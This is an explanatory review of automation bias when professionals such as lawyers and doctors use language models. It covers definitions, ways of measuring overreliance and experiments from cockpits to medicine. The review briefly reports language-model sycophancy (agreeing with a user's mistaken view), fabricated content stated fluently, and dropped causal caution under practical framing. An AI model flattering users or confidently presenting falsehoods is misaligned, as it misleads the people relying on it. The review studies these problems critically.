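# Automation bias among professionals who use language models: how it is measured and what reduces it

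## What automation bias is and why language models raise it again

Automation bias occurs when people use an automated aid's output in place of their own search and judgement, so that the aid's errors become their own. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since looked for it in medicine and military work. It now concerns many more people, because doctors, lawyers, consultants and analysts have begun to work with large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language.

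A fictional case introduces the main terms. A solicitor has to review a sixty-page supply agreement before a five o'clock call with a client who wants to leave the contract early. The solicitor uploads the agreement to an LLM and asks whether the client may terminate and what other risks the document contains. Within seconds, the LLM replies that the client may terminate on thirty days' notice under clause 14, explains how the clause fits with the rest of the contract, and lists four risks. Clause 14 does mention thirty days, but it gives only the supplier the right to terminate. Without reading clause 14, the solicitor tells the client to send notice.

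Acting on wrong advice from an aid, as the solicitor did, is a commission error. Missing a problem because the aid did not flag it is an omission error. The solicitor made this error too, by reading the list of four risks instead of the contract and so missing the automatic renewal clause on page 41, which the list left out. Suppose the solicitor also dismissed one of the four listed risks, which was real and serious, because they misremembered the supplier's older terms. Rejecting correct advice in this way is underreliance, while accepting wrong advice is overreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong.

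In the first weeks with the tool, the solicitor had looked up every clause it cited. The citations were nearly always right, and by the third month the solicitor had stopped checking them. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than its real failure rate calls for. An aid that fails once in ten thousand uses needs little checking, so nobody can judge whether a user is complacent without knowing how often the aid fails.

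Both relying too much on automation and rejecting it have had serious results. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. It also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts how the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the aircraft down. Researchers call a general tendency to reject automated advice algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues treat it as separate from automation bias, because a person without that bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms.

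### From cockpits to a theory of attention

The early research on automation bias came from a collaboration between the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and NASA's Ames Research Center. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed automation into the cockpit to reduce human error. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka described the worry that the new aids would also create new kinds of error and new opportunities for it. In *Automation bias*, a study of airline pilots flying with electronic displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the term as the omission and commission errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one often helps. In Skitka's flight simulations, people with an aid got more right overall, even though they missed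 events that the aid had missed.

Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors. A person may act on the aid's directive without looking at anything else, or may see that another source contradicts the aid and side with the aid anyway. The solicitor could have left clause 14 unopened, or could have read "the Supplier may terminate" and supposed that the LLM had found a matching right for the client elsewhere. A rule that lawyers must open every cited clause would address the first problem but might not help a lawyer who reads the clause and still defers to the LLM.

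Researchers typically studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to each. In their account, a person with several tasks has to divide attention among them, and tends to give less to a task that an aid already handles than to manual tasks that will not get done otherwise. Complacency therefore appears when people have several tasks at once. If the aid then fails, the person is attending to something else and doesn't read, or only half-reads, the information that would have exposed the failure. Earlier work had classed automation bias as a special case of biased decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey added that it depends on some of the same attentional processes as complacency.

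They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. They concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. This is a strong conclusion, and it is based on aids much simpler than an LLM. Still, their account helps explain why someone who knows that an aid can be wrong may let an error through when busy.

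It also fits a result that Kahn and colleagues take from a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied. If the same holds for LLMs, better models will make fewer errors, but users will be less likely to catch each one, so the total number that get through could go up or down.

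### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, though people often describe the solicitor's mistake as trusting the machine too much. They define reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions as far as circumstances allow. Workload, time and self-confidence all affect this process. A solicitor who seriously doubts LLMs may still pass on an unchecked answer at four minutes to five, and in Skitka's simulations students who underrated their aid's reliability still followed many of its wrong directives. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a count of what people accepted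 and rejected.

Attitudes still matter because they influence behaviour, even if they do not determine it. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. (Researchers also use the word for how well stated or felt confidence matches the actual rate of being right.) Lee and See also ask how specific the trust is, meaning whether a person distinguishes among a system's functions or has one overall opinion of it. Specificity has become more important with LLMs because they do many things, some better than others.

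### What changes when the aid is a language model

The aids in the early experiments gave short outputs of a fixed kind. In Skitka's simulator, the aid's messages appeared in one quarter of the screen, and participants could check them against gauges in another quarter, knowing the gauges were always accurate. The solicitor would have to check the model's output against a sixty-page document. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, draws a related contrast between laboratory analysers, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, and current AI systems, which supply interpretations and diagnostic suggestions that enter the clinician's thinking directly.

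An LLM's answer also comes as fluent prose with reasons attached, and researchers have tested what the reasons do. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed 125 people eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance examination, each with an LLM's answer, and paid them for judging correctly whether the answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers recruited high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation and too little to verify the answer. One group saw the answer alone. The other groups also saw one of four additions:

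- the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering
- a summary of that trace
- an explanation arguing that the answer was correct
- arguments both for and against the answer

People accepted 57.3% of answers when they saw the answer alone, 64.5% when they also saw the reasoning trace, and 66.0% when they also saw the supporting explanation. Palod and colleagues conclude that such reasons persuade without informing, but the reasons seem to have informed people somewhat. Acceptance of right answers rose from 61% to about 75% with either addition. Acceptance of wrong answers, calculated from the accuracy they report, rose only from about 53% to 55% with the trace and 58% with the explanation. Those differences are small for groups of 25. The group that saw no reasons had the highest share of wrong answers among those it accepted, at 47.3%. Acceptance of wrong answers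 was lowest, at about 47%, among people who saw arguments on both sides.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of LLM help with fact-checking, describes earlier findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting. Some explanations helped people use AI advice more efficiently, while others increased overreliance. Explanations can make people more likely to accept an answer, but it is unsettled whether they do more harm when the answer is wrong than good when it is right. That probably depends on the kind of explanation.

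Errors in LLM output look much like correct output. Kahn and colleagues observe that AI errors now often take the form of plausible falsehoods, whereas an obvious failure would at least alert the user. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. An answer may also be partly right, like the solicitor's list of four risks, so the user should neither accept nor reject all of it. The study by Palod and colleagues provides some evidence that errors are hard to spot. People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But the researchers had picked people who could not check the answers, so the study doesn't show how often a lawyer would spot a wrong paragraph about contract law. Only experiments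 on lawyers can show that.

Accuracy also varies from task to task, and a model's output gives little sign of this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the capabilities of leading systems "jagged". In February 2026 these systems could answer expert-level science questions but still struggled to count the objects in an image. The weak spots change with each generation of models, and users may still rely on impressions formed on last year's tool or on a different kind of task.

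Whether a language model warns against a causal claim can depend on how the user phrases the request. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four leading models statistical findings that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models held back from a causal claim and explained why in 91.7% to 100% of trials. When it asked for practical business advice on the same figures, they did so in 6.7% to 18.3%. A consultant who asks what a client should do about a set of numbers may therefore get a confident recommendation, while an academic who asks for scrutiny of the same numbers gets a warning. The experiment covered six scenarios, all about organisations adopting generative AI, and it tested models, not their users. It is a reasonable guess that users fail to notice when the caution is missing. Okumura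 argues that an LLM advises on every field in the same consistent voice, and a user who cannot verify claims in a particular field has little else to go on.

Finally, users can argue with an LLM, which they could not do with a cockpit alarm. This might help. When Okumura followed the practical answers with a one-sentence request to reconsider the judgement in terms of cause and effect, the models became cautious again in 71.4% to 100% of cases. But arguing might also do harm, because LLMs tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with what the user already seems to believe. If the solicitor replies that clause 14 surely lets the client out, the model may agree, and the solicitor may mistake this for a second opinion. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that sycophancy discourages critical evaluation in this way and that human-like conversation makes a model seem more competent. Their position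 paper includes no user experiment, so its account of how conversation affects professionals' reliance is best read as conjecture.

### Why professionals are a special case

Unlike the participants in Palod and colleagues' study, the solicitor can check the answer, and would understand clause 14 within a minute of opening it. A professional who passes on a wrong answer often has the knowledge to catch it but has not applied it. Expertise does not reliably prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and in one of the trials that Sánchez reviews, wrong model advice misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy.

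Professionals also have a duty to check. A lawyer answers to the client and the court for work that an LLM drafted, and lawyers who filed a brief citing six cases made up by an LLM were held responsible for it. In medicine, Sánchez notes, an identified, licensed clinician is responsible for unaided reasoning. Once an algorithm contributes, responsibility spreads across its developers, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it, though the clinician who signs the order is still the easiest to identify.

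Professionals lack the time to check every answer. According to Sánchez, vigilance declines with fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads, and Ibrahim and colleagues think skilled people are most likely to accept plausible errors when they have no time to evaluate them. The attentional account predicts automation bias under these conditions, which are also why busy professionals turn to LLMs in the first place. If the solicitor needs two hours to read the contract, reading it in full after every answer would protect the client but use up all the time the tool had saved. If the solicitor never read it, a wrong notice would eventually go out. A useful remedy has to help busy people catch more of the wrong answers without taking more time than they are willing to spend or leading them to reject the right ones.

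## How uncritical acceptance is measured

If a solicitor passes on an LLM's wrong answer about a contract clause, that alone does not show that the LLM caused the mistake, because a hurried solicitor might have misread the clause without any help. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what advice a person received, whether it was right and what the person then decided. They also need to estimate what the person would have decided without the advice, which is much harder.

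Questionnaires about reliance are easier to run, but they predict behaviour only loosely. In the fact-checking study *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported more reliance followed the AI's advice more often (r = .425), but their ratings explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

### Experimental designs

In the most common design, people answer a question alone, then see the AI's advice and may revise their answer. Of the 22 experiments on reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this design. It shows which answers changed after the advice appeared. But few professionals write down an answer before they open an LLM. Answering first may make them think harder or hold on to their first answer, so this design may understate how often they accept bad advice in ordinary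 work.

In four of the 22 experiments, some participants saw the AI's advice from the start, which is closer to how people use LLMs. With this design, researchers can't tell from a single case whether a person who ended up with the AI's answer would have reached it anyway. They therefore need comparable cases in which people work without the advice, so that they can estimate the AI's average effect, but not its effect on any one decision.

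Researchers also have to choose between planting errors in the advice and using errors the model makes itself. If they plant the errors, they know exactly what is wrong, can show everyone the same mistake and can put it in an easy case or a hard one. A trial with physicians in Pakistan planted errors in LLM advice. However, a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than one the model would make, and people who meet many errors in an hour may become more alert than they are at work. The model's own errors are realistic in kind and frequency, but they are likely to fall on difficult cases, where people also make mistakes unaided. Palod and colleagues combined the two approaches by using wrong answers that a model had actually given but controlling how many each participant saw.

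In another design, everyone sees the same advice, but it is labeled as coming from an AI for some people and from a person for others. Any difference between the groups then comes from what they believe about the source.

### One set of cases, several scores

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Two solicitors, Amira and Ben, each answer the same twenty yes-or-no questions about contracts, first alone and then again after seeing an LLM's answers. The LLM gets 12 right and 8 wrong. Amira and Ben each get 12 right alone, but not the same 12 as the LLM.

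| First answer | LLM's answer | Amira: cases | Amira: right in the end | Ben: cases | Ben: right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All cases | | 20 | 13 | 20 | 15 |

The common measures give these results:

| Measure | Formula | Amira | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
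| Rate of following wrong advice | final answers that match wrong advice ÷ all cases with wrong advice | 4/8 = 50% | 4/8 = 50% |
| Switch rate | switches to the AI's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the AI's | 1/8 = 13% | 7/12 = 58% |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 1/4 = 25% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 4/4 = 100% | 4/6 = 67% |
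| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all cases | 13/20 = 65% | 15/20 = 75% |

Amira and Ben follow wrong advice at the same rate, so they appear equally prone to overreliance by that measure. But Amira made all four of her mistakes before she saw the LLM's answers, while Ben gave up two right answers because of the LLM's. The switch rate reflects this difference, but it counts good and bad switches alike, and five of Ben's seven switches were improvements.

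Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, to address both problems. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas, which count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. On these scores, Amira is better at resisting bad advice and Ben is better at using good advice. Reporting only one score would make one solicitor look much better than the other.

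The two scores can also move in opposite directions in real experiments. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining advice from an AI system that was not an LLM. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, and lowered relative self-reliance by between 1 and 25 percent compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people follow both good and bad advice more often.

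Neither score covers cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. If the LLM repeats a solicitor's mistake, the solicitor may feel confirmed and stop checking, but the scores stay the same because no answer changes. A high rate of agreement is also a poor measure of the AI's influence. Campagner et al. (2026) studied 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians and found that decisions matched the AI up to 81% of the time, while the AI's influence and how appropriately the clinicians relied on it varied.

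Researchers also use the same word for different calculations. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for overreliance that divides abandoned right answers by all initial disagreements, which gives Ben 2 out of 12. Palod and colleagues calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which gives Ben 4 out of 15. Someone could therefore put Ben's tendency to accept wrong advice at 50%, 27% or 17% without an arithmetic error. Figures from two studies are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

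For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a consultant values a market at €100 million, the LLM estimates €200 million, and the consultant revises their estimate to €150 million. The weight of advice is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the consultant ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it in full. The score doesn't show whether the consultant was right to move, because it would be the same whether the true value was €190 million or €90 million.

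### Telling right from wrong, or just accepting more

A person can accept more right advice by judging it better or simply by accepting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

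response criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A sensitivity of zero means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative criterion means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive one means they lean towards rejecting it.

Amira accepted 75% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, which gives a sensitivity of 0.67 and a criterion of −0.34. Ben accepted 92% and 50%, which gives a sensitivity of 1.38 and a criterion of −0.69. So Ben was more inclined to accept advice and also better at separating right from wrong. Sensitivity does not measure how a person separates them, though. Someone who ignored the LLM but knew the law well would also score highly, because their answers would match the LLM's mainly when it was right.

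Applying the same formulas to the results of the experiment by Palod and colleagues gives a sensitivity of about 0.2 when people saw the answer alone, and between 0.4 and 0.6 when they also saw two-sided arguments, a one-sided supporting explanation or the model's reasoning trace. The criterion stayed near −0.2 with the two-sided arguments but moved to about −0.4 with either of the other two additions.

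### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

None of these scores shows how well a person could have done. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation. They score decisions by their expected payoff, which allows a missed cancer to count for more than an unnecessary scan. They then split a person's shortfall into two parts:

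total loss = (ideal payoff − ideal payoff at the person's own rate of reliance) + (ideal payoff at that rate − actual payoff)

The first bracket is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the second is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

To apply this to the two solicitors, suppose each right answer is worth one point and that, whenever Amira or Ben disagreed with the LLM, their hunch about who was right was correct. If they had acted on every hunch, Amira would have scored 16 and Ben 18. They scored 13 and 15, so each lost three points.

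Amira and Ben lost points for different reasons. Amira switched to the LLM's answer in only one of eight disagreements, and the highest possible score with one switch was 13. All of her lost points came from using the LLM too little. Ben switched seven times, and the highest possible score with seven switches was 17. He lost one point by switching too often and two by switching on the wrong questions. A warning that LLMs make mistakes might recover one point for Ben, but it would give Amira another reason to ignore good advice.

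Guo and colleagues applied the method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people working with an AI did better than people or the AI alone. Following the AI too often or too rarely accounted for only a small part of their remaining losses, so reducing their reliance on it overall would have helped little.

Comparing people's decisions with ideal ones can also reveal mistakes that counting accepted answers would miss. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. When two readings of a scan share a source of error, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

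The method is difficult to apply because researchers must specify what the person knew. They can do that in an experiment that supplies all the evidence, but it is much harder with a lawyer who has twenty years of experience with a particular kind of contract. The ideal score changes with what the researchers assume the person knew.

### When the advice is a long document

All these formulas assume that someone accepts or rejects an answer that is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues explain why this assumption often fails with LLMs. A model may argue for two options without recommending either, and a user may adopt its reasoning but reject its conclusion. Over a long conversation, an early suggestion from the model can shape a question that the user later thinks of as their own.

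Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the LLM's text survives, for example by counting the edits between its draft and the final document. This records adoption, but a lawyer who checked every line of a sound draft would get the same score as one who never read it, since both would leave it unchanged. They also propose tracking whether people open the sources and planting errors to see whether people verify the text. These ideas work better together. If a draft contains known errors, researchers can count how many a lawyer corrects, how many sound passages the lawyer needlessly removes and how many important omissions the lawyer notices. The last count would capture omission errors, which a measure based on accepted advice cannot detect.

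Researchers have rarely used these measures on professional work. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people, often recruited online, and most had participants choose from a fixed set of answers.

### Why a comparison group matters

A simulation with Spanish doctors shows how misleading a single acceptance rate can be. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) asked 13 family physicians to each hold 20 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM. The researchers had picked cases that were hard to diagnose. A separate assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, followed the conversation and suggested diagnoses. The physicians could see its suggestions in 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, only the researchers could see them.

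When physicians could see the assistant's suggestions, its main suggestion was wrong in 51 consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of these (57%). When the suggestions were hidden, physicians still made the same error as the assistant in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The 57% figure therefore likely overstates how often the assistant misled physicians. Many of these patients probably had symptoms that pointed both the physician and the model towards the wrong disease.

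The gap between the two rates is therefore a better estimate of the AI's influence. After adjustment for differences among physicians and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, −3 to +37 points; P = .09). The experiment does not establish that the AI misled the doctors, nor does it rule out a large effect. The assistant also based its suggestions on the conversation, and doctors who could see them may have asked different questions, so the 51 cases and the 47 cases may differ in more than whether the doctors saw suggestions.

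The assistant also helped. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was right in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% without them. The adjusted gain was 12.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 22.6. The first diagnosis was right in 56% of consultations with suggestions and 51% without them, but this difference was not statistically significant. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

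These gains may be larger than a clinic would see, because the researchers told physicians not to look anything up and most real cases are easier. In an exploratory analysis, the benefit came mainly from the harder cases, and doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter of cases. But the researchers ranked difficulty by how often unassisted doctors got each case right, which can create part of this pattern by chance. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

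### The effect of the AI label

The Spanish simulation compared having advice with having none, so it could not show whether doctors would have followed the same suggestions from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested the effect of the source in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then gave their own mark. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from a colleague or from an AI.

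The suggested mark was always wrong. The work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one.

In the harsh version, teachers corrected the unfairly low mark less when it carried an AI label. Their marks ended up an average of 1.59 points from the fair mark when they thought an AI had suggested the 5, and 1.39 points when they thought a colleague had, a raw difference of about 14%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%, and statistically significant. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

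Because the work and the suggested mark were identical, the label must have caused the difference in the harsh version. But the label's effect was small compared with the remaining error. Teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the harsh mark were off by 1.39 points on average, and leaving the mark at 5 would have put them off by 3. Some of that error may come from a tendency to stay near any suggested number, whoever suggested it. How much is unknown, because no group marked the same exercise without a suggestion.

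Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect largely to teachers' beliefs about the AI's competence. This explanation is less secure than the main result because they collected the competence ratings after teachers had given their marks, and because teachers rated human markers as more able than the AI in both versions. The experiment isolates the effect of the label well, but it leaves out much of what might make people defer to an LLM, such as fluent prose and a history of good answers. An LLM's total influence could therefore be larger or smaller.

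### The net effect of an aid

An aid that misleads people can still be worth having if it helps them more often. Its net effect on accuracy depends on how often it is right (a), how much it raises people's accuracy when it is right (g) and how much it lowers their accuracy when it is wrong (l):

net effect = a × g − (1 − a) × l

A rough calculation from the Spanish simulation puts both the gain from seeing a correct suggestion and the loss from seeing a wrong one at about 18 points. When the assistant's suggestion was right, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations with visible suggestions (82%) and in 47 of 73 with hidden ones (64%). If all the other correct first diagnoses came from consultations in which the assistant was wrong, physicians were right in 6 of 51 such cases when they saw its suggestion (12%) and in 14 of 47 when they did not (30%).

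The assistant was right in about 62% of all consultations, so the expected net effect was 0.62 × 18 − 0.38 × 18, or a gain of about 4 points in first diagnoses. The observed difference was slightly larger, at 5.6 points, partly because the assistant happened to be right more often when physicians could see it. The sample was small, with 13 doctors, and the first-diagnosis result was not significant, so the calculation is better as an illustration than as an estimate for clinics.

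An aid does more good than harm when its accuracy is above l ÷ (g + l), where g is the gain when it is right and l is the loss when it is wrong. Here that threshold is about 50%. If the gain and loss stayed the same, an assistant that was right 80% of the time would add about 11 points. But the loss could grow if people checked a more reliable aid less.

A remedy can reduce overreliance without improving decisions. Suppose an LLM answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Its users accept 90% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones. They get 72 questions right by accepting correct answers and 8 by rejecting wrong ones, for a total of 80. Then a warning makes them more suspicious of every answer, and both acceptance rates fall by 20 points. Overreliance drops from 60% to 40%, which would look like success if the researchers reported only that figure. But users now get 56 questions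 right by accepting correct answers and 12 by rejecting wrong ones, so their total falls from 80 to 68.

If the LLM had been right on only 50 of the questions, the same warning would have left the total at 65. On open-ended questions the result could be worse, because rejecting a wrong diagnosis helps only if the doctor then finds the right one.

A warning that lowers accuracy can still be worthwhile, because some mistakes do more harm than others. In the example with 80 right answers, the warning prevents 4 wrong acceptances and causes 16 wrong rejections. It would reduce total harm if accepting a wrong answer did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Accepting a made-up case in a court filing might be that harmful, but accepting a slightly inaccurate figure in an internal memo probably would not be.

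A pooled score can also overstate how well a remedy works. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured the share of decisions in which people accepted right advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised that share by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). When an AI is right more than half the time, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will tend to raise such a score, even if they get no better at spotting its mistakes.

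## Experiments with earlier automated aids

Before LLMs, researchers mostly studied aids that gave an alarm, a category or a number. Errors were easy to count because each output was either right or wrong. The early experiments used flight simulators, and later ones tested doctors who worked with alerts, automated readings and image-analysis software.

### Students and pilots in flight simulators

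Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students with and without a computer aid. Each of the 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marker on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. For half of the students, an aid announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

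The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Skitka reported to NASA that only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions and that 23% followed all six.

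The abstract of the 1999 paper states that students without an aid outperformed those with one. That was true when the aid failed, but not overall. The averages in Skitka's NASA report, with a few subtractions, give these numbers of correct responses per student:

| Type of event | Number of events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
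| Aid failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 (59%) | 5.8 (97%) |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 (35%) | about 6 (100%) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid added about eleven correct responses and removed about six. It raised accuracy by 13 points when it was right and lowered it by 52 points when it failed. If those effects had stayed the same, the net-effect formula shows that an aid that was right less than about 80% of the time would have done more harm than good. This threshold was higher than the roughly 50% in the Spanish simulation because the students did well without help, especially on the events where the aid failed, so the aid could raise their accuracy only a little but could lower it a lot.

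Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which an electronic display falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other signs of a fire. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

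One possible reason is that people treat an aid as a colleague who shares the work. In the student experiment, those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more commission errors (r = .66). They reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight.

Adding a human colleague did not help either. In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students who flew alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. On average, participants followed more than half of the aid's wrong instructions. The co-pilots had been told to watch for events but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, so a partner who only checked the aid might have caught more errors.

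### Steady reliability and divided attention

The students' aid failed only occasionally. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had already tested whether the pattern of an aid's failures affects how well people watch it. Forty people flew a simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

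The idea that reliable aids make people careless rests mainly on an experimental comparison between automation with constant reliability and automation with variable reliability. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant condition were substantially worse at catching the automation's failures. But some of them had an aid that performed poorly throughout. The result therefore suggests that people stop watching an aid when its performance seems settled, which could happen with a mediocre aid as well as an excellent one.

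When people had nothing to do except monitor the system, they caught failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of its reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey later built their attentional account on results of this kind. Their account implies that a professional checking one document with no competing tasks should be fairly safe from automation bias, but studies in medicine gave reason to doubt this.

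### Decision support in medicine

Medical researchers often count "negative consultations", in which wrong advice from the aid leads a clinician to abandon a correct first judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) take their benchmark from a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), which covered several such studies. Rates of negative consultation ranged from 6% to 11%. In most of these studies, clinicians chose between fixed options, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and few of the studies involved images.

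Rosbach and colleagues also credit a review by Lyell and Coiera with a pooled estimate that wrong advice from decision-support systems made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If this is a relative increase, as such estimates usually are, doctors who would have made 20 mistakes in 100 cases on their own would make about 25 with wrong advice. That effect is far smaller than the one in the flight simulator. Doctors can check the advice against their own knowledge, and they make many errors on hard cases even without advice.

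*Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of software that read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians accepted about a quarter of the software's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In 10% of the wrongly diagnosed cases, patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm or prevent clots.

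Lyell, Coiera and their collaborators also questioned whether divided attention fully explains automation bias. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary of this work, the bias also appears when people have a single task, so the difficulty of verifying the aid's output may be another cause. This would reconcile the medical results with those of Parasuraman and colleagues. Someone watching a gauge can check the automation at a glance, but a doctor may have to repeat most of the diagnosis to check a suggested one, which gives even an undistracted doctor a reason to skip the check.

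Direct tests of what makes the bias worse have given less clear results. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that warns of prescribing errors. Participants missed errors that the software did not flag and acted on warnings that were clinically wrong, but neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased these mistakes. Participants made far fewer prescribing errors when the software flagged them correctly. The paper concludes that helping clinicians verify the advice is key, but that the remedies tried by then, including some aimed at verification, had achieved little.

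### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known such experiment with medical AI, tested how well experience protects radiologists from automation bias. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. For every image, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

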